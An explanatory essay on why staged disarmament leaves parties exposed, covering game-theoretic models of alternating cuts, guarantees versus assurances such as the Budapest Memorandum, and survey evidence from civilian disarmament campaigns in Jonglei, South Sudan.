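# How Secure Parties Feel, and Whether They Cooperate, When Arms or AI Capabilities Are Reduced in Stages Without Replacement Protection

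## Why can giving up weapons in stages leave a party less safe?

Suppose a government collects the weapons of one community this month and those of the neighbouring community next year. In the meantime, the first community has no weapons to defend itself with, while its neighbour still has all of its own.

A staged reduction is the removal or limitation of a capability in a planned series of steps. The capability may be a village's rifles, a rebel army, a state's missiles or the ability to build and run a dangerous AI system. Even when the end result would be better for everyone, one party can be worse off partway through than when it started. This happens during the exposure window, the period in which a party has given up protection and a rival could still gain by attacking or cheating. A replacement guarantee is a credible promise that someone else will protect the party once it has given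 up its own means of protection. Such a guarantee could cover the exposure window, but often nobody offers one.

An older problem, the security dilemma, underlies this. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defined it as the problem that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy strong enough to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever Britain intended. When other states arm in response, they all end up with more weapons but are no safer.

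A staged reduction does not remove the dilemma, because parties worry about what their rivals keep. A party may hide twenty rifles under a barn floor only in case its neighbours cheat, but neighbours who hear of the rifles will suspect that it plans to cheat. This makes it important to have verification, which is checking that a party has done what it agreed to do. It is also why parties fear breakout, in which a party quickly rebuilds or resumes a capability it had given up or limited.

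Even parties who all want disarmament can fail to disarm. Jervis illustrated this with the "Stag Hunt", a game in which hunters catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each is tempted to chase a passing rabbit. When he applies the game to international politics, every player ranks general disarmament first and "being disarmed while others are armed" last. A player who is unsure whether the others will disarm therefore has a reason to keep its weapons, and the others can see that it has this reason.

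### A worked example

Suppose two sides, A and B, each hold 100 weapons, and a side gains by attacking if it has at least twice as many weapons as its opponent. If A cuts to 60 while B keeps 100, the ratio is about 1.7 and A is still safe. A becomes unsafe at 50 or fewer. At 45, for example, the ratio is 2.2 and B gains by attacking. Whether a programme leaves a side open to attack depends on the size of the steps and when each side takes them. The table lists A's holdings first, and A moves first unless both sides move together.

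| Schedule | Holdings after each move | Highest ratio | Does an attack ever pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cut 20 at the same moment | 80–80, 60–60, 40–40, 20–20 | 1.0 | No |
| A makes all its cuts of 20 before B starts | 80–100, 60–100, 40–100 | 2.5 | Yes, at the third move |
| Alternating cuts of 55 | 45–100 | 2.2 | Yes, at once |
| Alternating cuts of 40 | 60–100, 60–60, 20–60 | 3.0 | Yes, at the third move |
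| Alternating cuts of 20 | 80–100, 80–80, 60–80, 60–60, 40–60, 40–40, 20–40 | 2.0 | Yes, at the seventh move |
| Alternating cuts of 40 per cent of what remains | 60–100, 60–60, 36–60, 36–36, 22–36 and so on | 1.7 | No |

The alternating cuts of 20 are harmless at first, when each takes away a fifth of what A has, but dangerous near the end, when the same cut takes away half. Starting from equal holdings, a party can safely give up anything less than half of what it has left while the other side makes no cut. Steps that shrink along with the stockpile therefore stay within this limit, but they never reach zero. A party that goes to zero while the other side still has even one gun exceeds the limit. Only a simultaneous last step would avoid this, and that is difficult to arrange between people who do not trust each other.

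The 2-to-1 ratio is an assumption that simplifies a lot of military detail. If hills and fortifications raise it to 3 to 1, A is safe with 40 against 100 and can go down to 34. If an attacker needs an edge of only 1.2 to 1, a single cut of 20 is too much. Jervis made the general point that where defence is much more potent than offence, each side can be willing to have forces much smaller than the other's.

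### Five routes to insecurity

Most simply, a party can become less safe because its rival disarms later, as in the case of the two communities, or more slowly. If A and B each have 100 weapons and start disarming on the same day, but A surrenders 20 a month and B surrenders 5, then after three months A has 40 and B has 85, more than twice as many.

A and B may also disarm at exactly the same pace and both become vulnerable to a third party that never joined the agreement. When each has 40 weapons left, a third party with 100 has two and a half times as many as either. Winston Churchill had a similar worry as First Lord of the Admiralty. Jervis quotes his complaint that small states were buying great warships they did not need for their own survival, and that purchase, diplomacy or duress might add those ships to the forces against Britain. An agreement with a single naval rival would not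 have removed that threat.

Weapons also let a party enforce the deal it disarms under. A rebel movement might agree to disband in return for cabinet seats and army commands. While the movement has its fighters, the government risks another war if it withholds the posts. Once the fighters have gone home, the government can withhold them at little risk, so disarming can leave the rebels worse off even if nobody attacks them.

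The danger depends on how quickly a party can undo the loss. In the example, A has 45 weapons against 100 and needs only six more to get back above the line. Its exposure window lasts as long as it takes to make them, whether that is a week or two years. Two sides with equal counts may differ in how quickly they can rearm. If A has melted down 55 weapons and B has locked 55 in a depot an hour away, only B has an easy breakout. Jervis argued that states which can survive a surprise attack can safely wait and mobilise late, and he showed how people can disagree about whether such a margin exists. American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a time, but the programme's advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain.

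Finally, verification itself can make a party less safe, because an inspector who counts A's 60 weapons may also find that 30 of them do not work. The real ratio was already 100 to 30, but the inspection reveals it to B. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives a historical example of how revealing information can weaken a party. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even, provided that Japan attacked at once. Correcting the Russians might have won Japan a better offer, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

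Better timing of the steps helps when a rival disarms too slowly, but it does nothing about an armed outsider and little about the loss of enforcement.

### The commitment problem

The loss of enforcement is one case of a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one side will later have reason to break it and cannot credibly promise not to. Three authors developed the standard versions of this idea, and they differ on whether small steps help.

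Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, found that the civil wars she studied seldom ended in a lasting settlement without an outside guarantor. She argued that the parties to a civil war, if they are to live in one country, must disband or merge their forces when no neutral police force or legitimate government exists to protect them. By complying with the treaty, they lose the power to enforce it. States that make peace take their armies home, so a state whose enemy cheats is roughly where it was before the settlement. In her account, the parties to a civil war cannot believe a promise to honour the terms, even one made in good faith, and they become so anxious about their future safety that the smallest violation alarms them.

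She then argued that the parties could not get round the problem by disarming step by step. A plan can postpone full demobilisation, or make it gradual and reciprocal, but in a civil war the parties must eventually complete it. At some point in the process, a group can no longer defend itself alone. Both sides know that the opponent need only wait for that point, so they either don't comply at all or stop at the first sign that the other side is breaking the agreement. Groups will also refuse a plan that carries even a slight chance of annihilation. The new institutions that might protect them are untested, and their staff come from the former enemies.

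Fearon illustrated the problem with two gunslingers who know each other's preferences perfectly, so misunderstanding plays no part. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise of peace. Repeated interaction often sustains cooperation in other games, but it doesn't help here because the victim of the first betrayal is dead and can't retaliate.

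For states the same reasoning gives an inequality. Let *p*<sub>f</sub> be A's chance of winning a war if A strikes first, *p*<sub>s</sub> its chance if B does, and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> the costs of war to each side, as shares of whatever they are disputing. A peace that neither side wants to break exists only if

*p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub> < *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

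If war costs each side 0.1, a peaceful bargain is possible when striking first raises A's chance of winning from 0.45 to 0.60, but not when it raises that chance from 0.35 to 0.65. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages are often large enough to rule out peace. Even the leaders of 1914, who thought the advantages were large, did not reason that war would come whatever they agreed. Fearon considered it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of workable bargains and so make other causes of war more dangerous.

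Fearon's account of preventive war bears more directly on reductions in stages. In his model, a state that expects to become weaker may fight now because a stronger rival could later extract poor terms from it without a war. The state doesn't need to expect an attack or think the rival is greedy. By the same logic, a party that expects a disarmament schedule to leave it weak at the third step has a reason to refuse the first. The rival's goodwill doesn't remove that reason, because its future advantage would tempt it to demand better terms.

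Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that Fearon's cases share a mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. Let *M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub> be what each side could secure by fighting now, *M*<sub>1</sub>′ what side 1 could secure by fighting one period later, *V* the value of everything the two have to divide from now on, and *δ* the weight they give to the next period relative to this one. Bargaining breaks down when

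*δM*<sub>1</sub>′ − *M*<sub>1</sub> > *V* − (*M*<sub>1</sub> + *M*<sub>2</sub>).

If power shifts towards side 1 in one period by more than the two sides together save by not fighting, side 1 cannot credibly promise enough of its future gains to keep side 2 from fighting now. For very patient states, the condition for preventive war is Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the rise in side 1's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the prize that a war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, any shift above 25 percentage points meets this condition.

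The size of the steps matters. Powell reports a result of Fearon's that seems at first to contradict Walter. When two states bargain over territory that is itself a source of strength, and each small concession changes the odds of victory only a little, they never fight. War becomes possible when a concession makes the odds jump, as the loss of a mountain pass might. Powell added that if war destroys a fixed share *d* of the prize, the jump must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*), which is again 25 percentage points in the case above.

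Walter's threshold is such a jump, and much of the disagreement about gradual disarmament is over whether one exists. Small steps can keep the peace if a party's prospects decline smoothly as it gives up weapons. But if its prospects drop sharply at some point, as at 50 weapons in the worked example, some party has to take the step that crosses that point, however small the step is. Applying this result about land to weapons is an inference, though a natural one, because both affect the odds of winning. The result is also less reassuring than it appears. In the smooth case, the weakening state avoids war because each demand leaves it indifferent between yielding and fighting, but the demands continue and its position keeps getting worse.

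### Guarantees and assurances

When warring parties have no one to enforce their settlement, Walter argues, an outside power can do so by making cheating no more rewarding than compliance. She set three conditions for believing an outsider's promise to enforce a settlement: it must have its own interest in keeping the promise, be able and willing to punish violators by force, and be able to show its resolve, for instance by stationing troops where an attacker would run into them. The Anya Nya rebels in Sudan delayed signing the Addis Ababa agreement until Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia personally guaranteed their safety, and the UNITA rebels in Angola refused to start demobilising before a UN force of 12,000 was in place.

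An assurance is weaker than a guarantee. Whoever gives one promises not to attack, or to consult if trouble comes, but does not promise to fight on the party's behalf. The best-known example is the *Budapest Memorandum* (1994), which Ukraine received when it gave up the nuclear weapons left on its soil after the Soviet collapse. According to CISAC's *Budapest Memorandum Myths*, Ukraine had asked for guarantees, but the United States and Britain would offer only assurances, because "guarantee" implied a commitment to use military force and the US Senate would probably not have agreed to one. A speaker at Brookings (2014) made the same distinction, saying that NATO allies, Japan and South Korea have guarantees but Ukraine did not get one.

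Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's territory and to refrain from force and economic coercion. They also promised to seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council, but only if there was aggression or a threat of aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used". A further clause, which OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum* reproduces, required them to consult if a question arose about these commitments.

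A promise not to attack is weak when it comes from the likely attacker, because the commitment problem gives reason to doubt it. A promise to consult can still be useful. Lawfare cites Oleksandr Chalyi, a former senior Ukrainian diplomat, who credited informal consultations under the Budapest Memorandum with helping to resolve a crisis with Russia over Tuzla Island in 2003, though this is one participant's recollection of a small dispute. Hoffman's *Assurances Are Not Guarantees* is harsher, concluding that the memorandum's collapse should end the use of assurances to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

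### Danger, fear and the decision to comply

A party can be safe or in danger, feel safe or afraid, and give up its weapons or refuse, in any combination. Suppose that A has 45 weapons and B reports 80, a ratio of 1.8. If B has hidden another 15, A is in danger but may feel safe. If A suspects B of hiding 20 when B has hidden none, A is safe but feels exposed. How safe A feels does not determine what it does next. A frightened community may hand over its rifles because soldiers have come to collect them, and a confident one may refuse because it wants to keep its advantage. Whether a party complies is therefore poor evidence of how secure it feels.

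Jervis argued that decision makers act on how vulnerable they feel. He divided this feeling into how much a party will give up for additional safety and how likely it thinks others are to turn on it. After the First World War, France saw Germany as more of a threat than Britain did, was readier to give up other things for security, and kept a larger army.

Walter wrote that a disarmament plan that is 95 per cent free of risk may look acceptable on paper, but that the groups it concerns will often still reject it. If a group believes the remaining risk of destruction is 5 per cent and would otherwise go on fighting, rejecting the plan implies that it considers destruction more than nineteen times as bad as peace is good, both compared with continued war. Some groups may well see it that way, but others may simply not believe the risk is that low. An observer who sees only the refusal cannot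 tell which reason applies. The difference matters because better inspection might persuade a group that doubts the figure, but not one that accepts it and still finds the risk too high.

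## Can small alternating steps do the work of a guarantee?

Walter objected that gradual disarmament only postpones the point at which a group can no longer defend itself. Game theorists have since looked for schedules that make this point harmless to reach, because the other side gains more by taking its own next step than by exploiting the step just taken. Such schedules exist and need no outside protector, but they depend on each side seeing what the other gives up, and most of them leave someone worse off for a while.

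### Taking turns to give things up

*Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) starts with a game in which two players each have several options, and their choices together determine both payoffs. Before choosing, the players take turns permanently giving up options. On each turn, a player may remove some of its own options or end the removals. Both players then choose simultaneously from the options they have left once either player ends the removals.

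Whether a plan holds depends on the players' security levels. A player's security level is the payoff it can secure for itself whatever the other player does. Suppose that it is player *b*'s turn, that the players have the options *T*<sub>0</sub> and *T*<sub>1</sub> left, and that the plan leads to a final outcome *o* worth *u*<sub>*b*</sub>(*o*) to *b*. By Lemma 1 of the paper, the plan can hold as an equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing its own behaviour alone, if and only if at every turn

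sec<sub>*b*</sub>(*T*<sub>0</sub>, *T*<sub>1</sub>) ≤ *u*<sub>*b*</sub>(*o*).

The final choices must also be an equilibrium of the game that remains. If the player whose turn it is could guarantee itself a higher payoff than the plan gives it, it would halt and take that payoff. Otherwise, the other player can keep it to the plan by threatening to halt immediately and hold it to its security level.

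The inequality covers only the player whose turn it is. It does not limit how far the player who has just moved may fall, and that player is the one in the exposure window.

Deng and Conitzer illustrate this with an extended prisoner's dilemma. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column plays Painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0.1, 0 |
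| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Row plays Painful** | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Defect is the best choice for each player whatever the other does, so without disarmament both defect and get 1. If Row gives up Defect and play stops there, Column still defects and Row's best reply is Painful, which leaves both worse off, with 0.5 each. But Column can choose to give up Defect too instead of stopping at 0.5. Cooperate then becomes the best choice for both players, and each gets 3.

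Row's security level, by contrast, falls from 0.5, which Row can guarantee by defecting, to 1/12, or about 0.083, once Row gives up Defect. Column can then hold Row to zero if Row always cooperates or always plays Painful. Row's safest strategy is therefore to randomize, playing Cooperate with probability 5/6 and Painful with probability 1/6. Row then averages 0.5 × 1/6 if Column defects and 0.1 × 5/6 if Column plays Painful, both of which equal 1/12.

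| Stage | Payoff to each if play stops here | Row's security level | Column's security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has disarmed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Row has given up Defect | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.5 |
| Both have given up Defect | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each player's result triples, but the minimum it is guaranteed drops from 0.5 to 0.1 and stays there. Row feels better off at the end if it judges its safety by what it expects to happen, but it correctly feels less safe than before if it judges by the worst that Column could do.

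### Keeping a deterrent until last

Row can risk going first because it keeps the Painful option. If Row gave up Defect and didn't have Painful, it could only cooperate, and Column would defect and get 4. Row can use Painful to reduce that payoff to 0.5.

*Disarmament Games with Resources* (Deng and Conitzer, 2018) uses the same device, but the players give up weapons or other resources instead of abstract choices. Suppose A and B each have two weapons, *x* and *y*. Using *x* raises the user's payoff by 1 and lowers the victim's by 2. Using *y* also lowers the victim's payoff by 2 but gains the user nothing. If nobody disarms, the best equilibrium is for both to use *x* alone, which leaves each with −1. Each can reach 0 if A first destroys its *x*, B then destroys both its weapons, and A finally destroys its *y*. If B refuses to disarm after A's first step, A can use *y*, and B ends up with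 −1 at best.

Threatening to use a weapon protects A during a reduction only if A would be willing to use it, however much damage it could do. In their 2017 paper, Deng and Conitzer allowed punishments that hurt the punisher. In 2018 they also analysed plans that rest only on threats a player would have reason to carry out, by asking what each player can secure against an opponent that refuses to harm itself. The plan with *x* and *y* passes this stricter test because using *y* does not lower A's payoff. If it lowered A's payoff by even 0.1, B could expect A not to use *y*, so B could keep its own *x* and gain 1.

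Row's Painful option passes too. Against a Column that defects, it gives Row 0.5, while cooperating gives it nothing.

### If the other side may not follow

Deng and Conitzer's players always take a step that pays. In practice a parliament may vote the step down, or a general may refuse to hand over the guns. Suppose Column completes its step only with probability *q*. If it fails and the two then play what remains in the normal way, Row gets 0.5. Moving first beats staying put, which is worth 1, when

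3*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) > 1,

which means that *q* must exceed 0.2. If a Column that fails to follow also turns hostile and holds Row to its security level, Row gets 1/12 and *q* must exceed 11/35, or about 0.31. These thresholds are arithmetic on Deng and Conitzer's payoffs and do not appear in their paper.

The 0.31 figure assumes that Column would have left Row alone if Row had not moved. If a hostile Column would have acted against Row anyway and held Row to 0.5, Row has less to lose by moving, and a *q* of about 0.17 is enough.

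Both thresholds are low because mutual cooperation is worth so much. If it were worth 1.2 instead of 3, Row would need *q* above 0.71 even when a failed step led to normal play. The loss from a failed step matters even more. If Row valued a failed step at −100 because it meant destruction, it would need *q* above 0.98 to move, even if mutual cooperation were worth 3.

### The last step

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, with no Painful option, the players cannot disarm by giving up whole options. Once A gives up Defect, B can secure 4 by defecting, which is more than the 3 B would get under the plan, so the plan fails Lemma 1. Deng and Conitzer therefore let the players give up Defect in part, by lowering a cap on the probability of choosing it. The cap can also represent a limit on a quantity, such as the share of its resources that a side may devote to arms.

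Suppose A's cap is *a* and B's is *b*. Both sides defect as much as they are allowed to, so A's payoff is 3 + *a* − 3*b*. A side that reduces its cap by 1 therefore lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other side's by 3.

If both sides know which cut is the last, this exchange fails. The side due to make that cut will get nothing in return, so it keeps what it has. The other side foresees this and won't make the cut before it, and so on back to the first cut. Deng and Conitzer's remedy is to end disarmament at random, with probability *δ* after each cut, so that neither side ever knows that its next cut will be the last.

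Let *k* be the share of its current cap that a side keeps at each cut. When B is about to cut, it can look forward to A's next cut, which will be *k* times as large as its own, is worth three times as much per unit, and will come with probability 1 − *δ*. B goes ahead if 3*k*(1 − *δ*) is at least 1, which gives Deng and Conitzer's condition:

1/(3(1 − *δ*)) ≤ *k* < 1.

A moves first in each round and gets a reply as large as its own cut. It needs only *δ* ≤ 2/3, which holds for any *k* that meets the condition.

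The table gives the largest cuts the condition allows, followed by the average payoffs if both sides make cuts of that size. The averages are calculated from Deng and Conitzer's model. Without disarmament, each side would get a payoff of 1.

| Chance of interruption after each cut (*δ*) | Smallest share kept (*k*) | Largest cut | First mover's average payoff | Second mover's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
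| 0.1 | 0.37 | 63% | 2.53 | 2.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 52% | 1.75 | 2.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 33% | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 17% | 1.04 | 1.50 |

Steps must be smaller when interruption is more likely. When each side cuts by a fixed proportion, A's reply is always smaller than the cut it answers. If the reply is also unlikely to come, it cannot be much smaller than that cut, so *k* must be close to 1.

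A can still lose under this schedule. If the coin ends disarmament right after A's first cut, A's payoff is *k*. With *δ* at 0.1 and the largest allowed cut, A has a one in ten chance of ending up with 0.37 instead of the 1 it started with. A guarantor would cover A in that case, whereas the schedule only makes the risk worth taking on average.

The condition also leaves out military survival. In the earlier example, where an attack is worthwhile at a ratio of 2 to 1, a cut of 63 per cent would invite an attack at once. In a real programme, each step has to be small enough for the side making it to survive, as well as small enough to keep the other side interested.

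In an example from Deng and Conitzer's 2018 paper, A and B each have only weapon *x* and take turns destroying half of what they have left, with A going first. If play stopped before any cuts, or after each successive cut, A's payoffs would be −1, −1.5, −0.5, −0.75, −0.25 and so on towards 0, and B's would be −1, 0, −0.5, 0, −0.25. A loses ground each time it cuts and more than recovers it when B cuts in return. Only the first cut takes A below its starting payoff, so once B has replied to that cut, A's payoff never falls as low again. This holds for halving with these payoffs but may not hold for other schedules.

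Deng and Conitzer proved in 2017 that with partial removal, two players can reach at least any pair of payoffs that the game allows and that gives each player more than their starting security level, or come as close as they like in a limited number of rounds. Sometimes the best they can do is stop halfway. If defecting against a cooperator pays 12 instead of 4, the players cannot get all the way to mutual cooperation, but they can settle with both caps near one half, where each gets 4 on average instead of 3.

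### Steps that nobody can take back

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, reached a similar result by studying two players who can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. They mention disarmament between warring parties as an example, because complex weapons may be hard to rebuild once destroyed. Irreversibility stops either side from going back on its cuts, but it also stops a wronged side from rearming in response. Its only way to punish the other side is to stop making cuts. A side that has already given up everything has nothing left to withhold, so cooperation has to grow gradually, and in their model it never quite reaches its limit.

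How close alternating steps come to a guarantee depends on what the last weapons are worth to their owner. If each unit given up always means the same loss for its owner and the same gain for the other side, sufficiently patient players approach full cooperation. With a loss of 1 and a gain of 3, as in the prisoner's dilemma above, the best schedule keeps a share 1/(3*β*) of the remaining arms at each step, where *β* is the weight a player gives to the next period relative to this one. This is the lower limit in Deng and Conitzer's condition, with *β* in place of 1 − *δ*. Impatience and the risk of interruption have the same effect, since both make the other side's next cut count for less. If *β* is 1/3 or less, no cooperation is possible.

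The outcome is different if each unit given up is a greater loss than the one before. In one of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, a player cooperating at level *c* loses *c*²/2 and its partner gains *c*. The best level for the pair is 1. With *β* at 0.8, the players start at 0.4 and level off at 0.8. Near full cooperation, another small step adds almost nothing to the joint gain, but each side still benefits from holding back. This case seems closer to most real disarmament than the one where every unit is an equal loss, because a militia may give up its spare rifles first and the ones it relies on last. It suggests that small steps alone will tend to stall while both sides still have some weapons, though very patient players will stall close to full disarmament.

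Lockwood and Thomas also found that a little reversibility helps. If players can take back a small part of what they have given up, a cheater gains more but can also be punished more severely, and the effect on punishment is stronger. In this model, an equal and limited ability to rearm therefore supports deeper cuts, even though parties usually fear breakout. The players are symmetrical, so the result should not reassure a side that has melted down its weapons while its rival has only stored its own.

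### Rivals with unknown motives

In all these models, each player knows what the other wants. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, asked how trustworthy states can reassure each other when they lack this knowledge. His main result is that they can use costly signals, provided that trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

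*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out a two-round version of his model. A benign player gets 2 if both sides cooperate, 1 if it defects against a cooperator, 0 if both defect and −1 if it cooperates and the other defects. A hostile player gets 2 for defecting against a cooperator and only 1 if both cooperate. Each player knows its own type, and its level of trust, *t*, is the probability that the other is benign. The first-round payoffs are those of the second round multiplied by a factor *α*.

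In a single round, a benign player would cooperate only if *t* were above one half. With two rounds it can do better, because the first can serve as a test. Benign players pass the test by cooperating, and hostile players reveal themselves by defecting. When *t* is below one half, these payoffs imply that the test works only if

2*t* ≤ *α* ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

If *α* is lower, hostile players sometimes cooperate in the first round too, because they give up little for a chance to cheat when more is at stake. If it is higher, benign players won't risk cooperating. With *t* at one third, the first round can be worth from about 0.67 to 2 times as much as the second. With *t* at one tenth, the range is only 0.20 to 0.25. Some level of stakes always works, but distrustful parties have very little room for error in finding it.

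This changes the advice about step size. Small steps are safe in Deng and Conitzer's game, but in Kydd's a step can be too small to show whether a party is peaceful or treacherous. For example, either kind of militia would be equally willing to hand in rusted rifles. The psychologist Charles Osgood's proposal for unilateral first steps has the same problem.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. The levels of trust were one third, one half and two thirds, and *α* ran from 0.2 to 2. As the model predicts, benign pairs cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Benign players made up less than 60 per cent of those who cooperated in the first round when *α* was 0.2, and nearly 85 per cent when it was 2.

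But the players cooperated much less than they should have. At the highest level of trust, the model predicts that benign pairs always cooperate in the second round, but they did so at most 54 per cent of the time. At the lowest level, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. Caution cost them money. With high trust and *α* at 0.6, a benign player who cooperated in the first round could expect to earn $0.91 in total, compared with $0.65 for one who defected.

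Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that dislike of risk may explain part of this, but they also found that the cautious players judged their partners less accurately. Among benign players in situations where cooperation made sense, those who defected in the first round guessed the other player's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated. It is unclear how closely students playing for about a dollar resemble ministers or rebel commanders, but the experiment gives a reason not to design a schedule that works only if everybody draws the right conclusion from a concession.

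### When the assumptions fail

Deng and Conitzer assume that players know each other's payoffs exactly. If Column secretly got 3.2 from defecting against Painful, instead of 0.5, Column would stop once Row had disarmed. Row could not have predicted this from the payoffs it believed Column had. It is not always wise for a party to correct such mistakes. Aumann (2025), in *Game Theoretic Aspects of Gradual Disarmament*, distinguishes cases where a player should disclose what it knows, should disclose only part of it, or cannot gain from it in the long run.

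The steps must also be visible, because a threat to stop cutting deters a side from skipping a cut only if the other side would notice. Deng and Conitzer leave hidden steps to future research, but a rough extension of their prisoner's dilemma can cover them. If inspectors catch a skipped cut only half the time, the expected future loss from skipping is halved. With *δ* at 0.1, the sides could make up for this by keeping 74 per cent of their arms at each cut instead of 37. Weak verification, like a high chance of interruption, therefore slows disarmament, and no step size helps if nobody can detect a skipped cut.

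Many capabilities cannot be divided. A state with one submarine cannot give up a tenth of it, and some dangerous AI abilities may be just as hard to split. The parties then need a workable order in which to give up whole items, and one may not exist. Deng and Conitzer showed that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the number of items grows. Even when weapons are divisible, their 2018 model assumes that the effects of different weapons add up. This isn't true of guns and ammunition, since a side that gives up all its ammunition has in effect given up its guns too. The halving schedule also relies on prospects changing smoothly, so it does not answer Walter's point about thresholds.

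With more than two parties, gradual disarmament is still possible in theory if resources are divisible and everyone takes part. Finding the shortest schedule becomes NP-complete, even if each party has only one kind of weapon. Rearming adds a further problem, which *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a paper on cooperation between language models, illustrates with a simple game. The players do best if they disband their forces early, but a player that has disbanded can rebuild and seize its neighbours' undefended territory. The others can prevent this only if they can coordinate a punishment. If all the players wait until the last turn to disband, they don't need to be able to coordinate, but they gain much less from peace.

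Even where a good schedule exists, the parties may not follow it. Deng and Conitzer's 2018 model always has another equilibrium in which nobody disarms, because a party that expects no disarmament in return has no reason to start. They think it reasonable to expect players to choose a better equilibrium once someone has identified it, but the laboratory results give some reason to doubt that players will.

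Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, avoid this guess by looking for changes to a game that are certain to leave every player better off, given only mild assumptions about how people play. In the extended prisoner's dilemma, Row's first step fails that standard because on its own it lowers both payoffs from 1 to 0.5. A joint promise to give up Defect meets it. Each side would promise on condition that the other does the same, so neither would have to go first. This also works in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where alternating whole steps fail. But the promises have to be binding. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that reputation or an outside authority such as a court could enforce them. Such a court is already close to a guarantor. Without one, the parties must rely on reputation, which matters little to a side that expects to win outright by cheating once.

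## Do people feel less safe after their community has been disarmed?

Some people feel less safe after their community is disarmed, but others who lived through the same campaign can say the opposite. Much of the survey evidence comes from Jonglei, a huge state with few roads in what is now South Sudan. Many families there keep their wealth in cattle, which armed raiders steal, and soldiers and police are often too far away to help, so people rely on rifles to protect their herds as well as themselves. The authorities have tried several times to collect these rifles, each time without providing other protection that people could rely on.

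### The campaign of 2006

In January 2005 a peace agreement ended the civil war between northern and southern Sudan. The southern rebels, the Sudan People's Liberation Army (SPLA), became the army of a new regional government, and that December they set out to disarm civilians in Jonglei. *Jonglei 2010* (Young, 2010) traces the fighting that followed to a dispute over grazing. The Lou Nuer, who have too little dry-season pasture of their own, refused to leave their guns behind when they took their cattle onto their Dinka neighbours' land. Chiefs and politicians appealed to them without success. The SPLA then took the guns by force, fighting a loose militia of young Lou herders called the White Army.

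Garfield reports in *Violence and Victimization after Civilian Disarmament* (2007) that soldiers collected more than 3,000 weapons and that an estimated 1,600 soldiers and militiamen died, about one for every two weapons. The United Nations then backed a gentler effort in Akobo county, where local committees collected 1,200 to 1,400 weapons. Nobody died as a direct result, though everyone understood that force would follow if people refused.

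The campaign stopped before it reached the Murle, a people of south-eastern Jonglei whom most of their neighbours fear. The Murle soon attacked the communities that had disarmed, and the Lou Nuer, who suffered most, quickly bought or found new guns. Within two years, Young writes, Jonglei was "again awash in weapons". In the example with 100 weapons on each side, the disarmed communities resemble A when it makes all its cuts before B starts, but the Murle, in B's position, never started disarming.

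When a new campaign began in 2009, the SPLA commander, Peter Bol Kong, again disarmed the Lou first. He told Young that the Murle were so widely hated that their armed neighbours could quickly overwhelm them if they were disarmed first. Whichever group went first would be exposed, and his division of fewer than 6,000 soldiers was too small to protect it. Young thought the task needed 20,000. In December 2009 Lou herders obeyed the order to go to their dry-season pastures without guns, and local officials reported Murle attacks every day, including one at a pasture where Bol Kong had promised security. A district official asked who was guilty, "those who tell us to put down our weapons or those who attack us".

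### The survey of January 2007

Garfield's team interviewed 880 people in five of Jonglei's eleven counties. Four of the five (Ayod, Duk, Nyirol and Uror) had already been through disarmament. In the fifth, Pibor, where the Murle live, a mostly peaceful collection of weapons had only just begun. Interviewers chose households by spinning a bottle at the centre of a settlement and walking in the direction it pointed, stopping at homes along the way.

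In the disarmed counties, 63.9 per cent said that security in their area was better than before the 2005 peace. In Pibor only 38.2 per cent said so, and the same share saw no change. On their own, these figures suggest that people feel safer after disarmament, but 23.5 per cent of respondents in the disarmed counties also said that it had caused more fighting, and 21.7 per cent in Pibor expected that fewer firearms would make them less safe. When asked how many firearms a family needs to protect itself and its cattle, 78.3 per cent of the 660 people who answered said at least one.

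The survey also asked about robberies, fights, other attacks and violent deaths since the peace. People in Ayod reported 1.05 of these events per household member, and the rate in the other disarmed counties ranged from 0.75 to 0.96. In Pibor, where people still had their guns, it was 0.22. People there were less satisfied with their security but reported far less violence. Garfield thought their weapons probably deterred attackers.

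This comparison is not reliable because the sample was not random. The team had one vehicle and worked in settlements on or near three main roads, so it missed the most remote people, who may also be the hardest to protect.

The baseline causes more problems because Garfield asked people to compare the present with the time before the 2005 peace, not the time before disarmament. Someone in Ayod who said that things were better may have been thinking of the end of the civil war. The counts of violent events have the same problem because they cover the whole two years since the peace, including raids from before the guns were collected and violence during the campaign.

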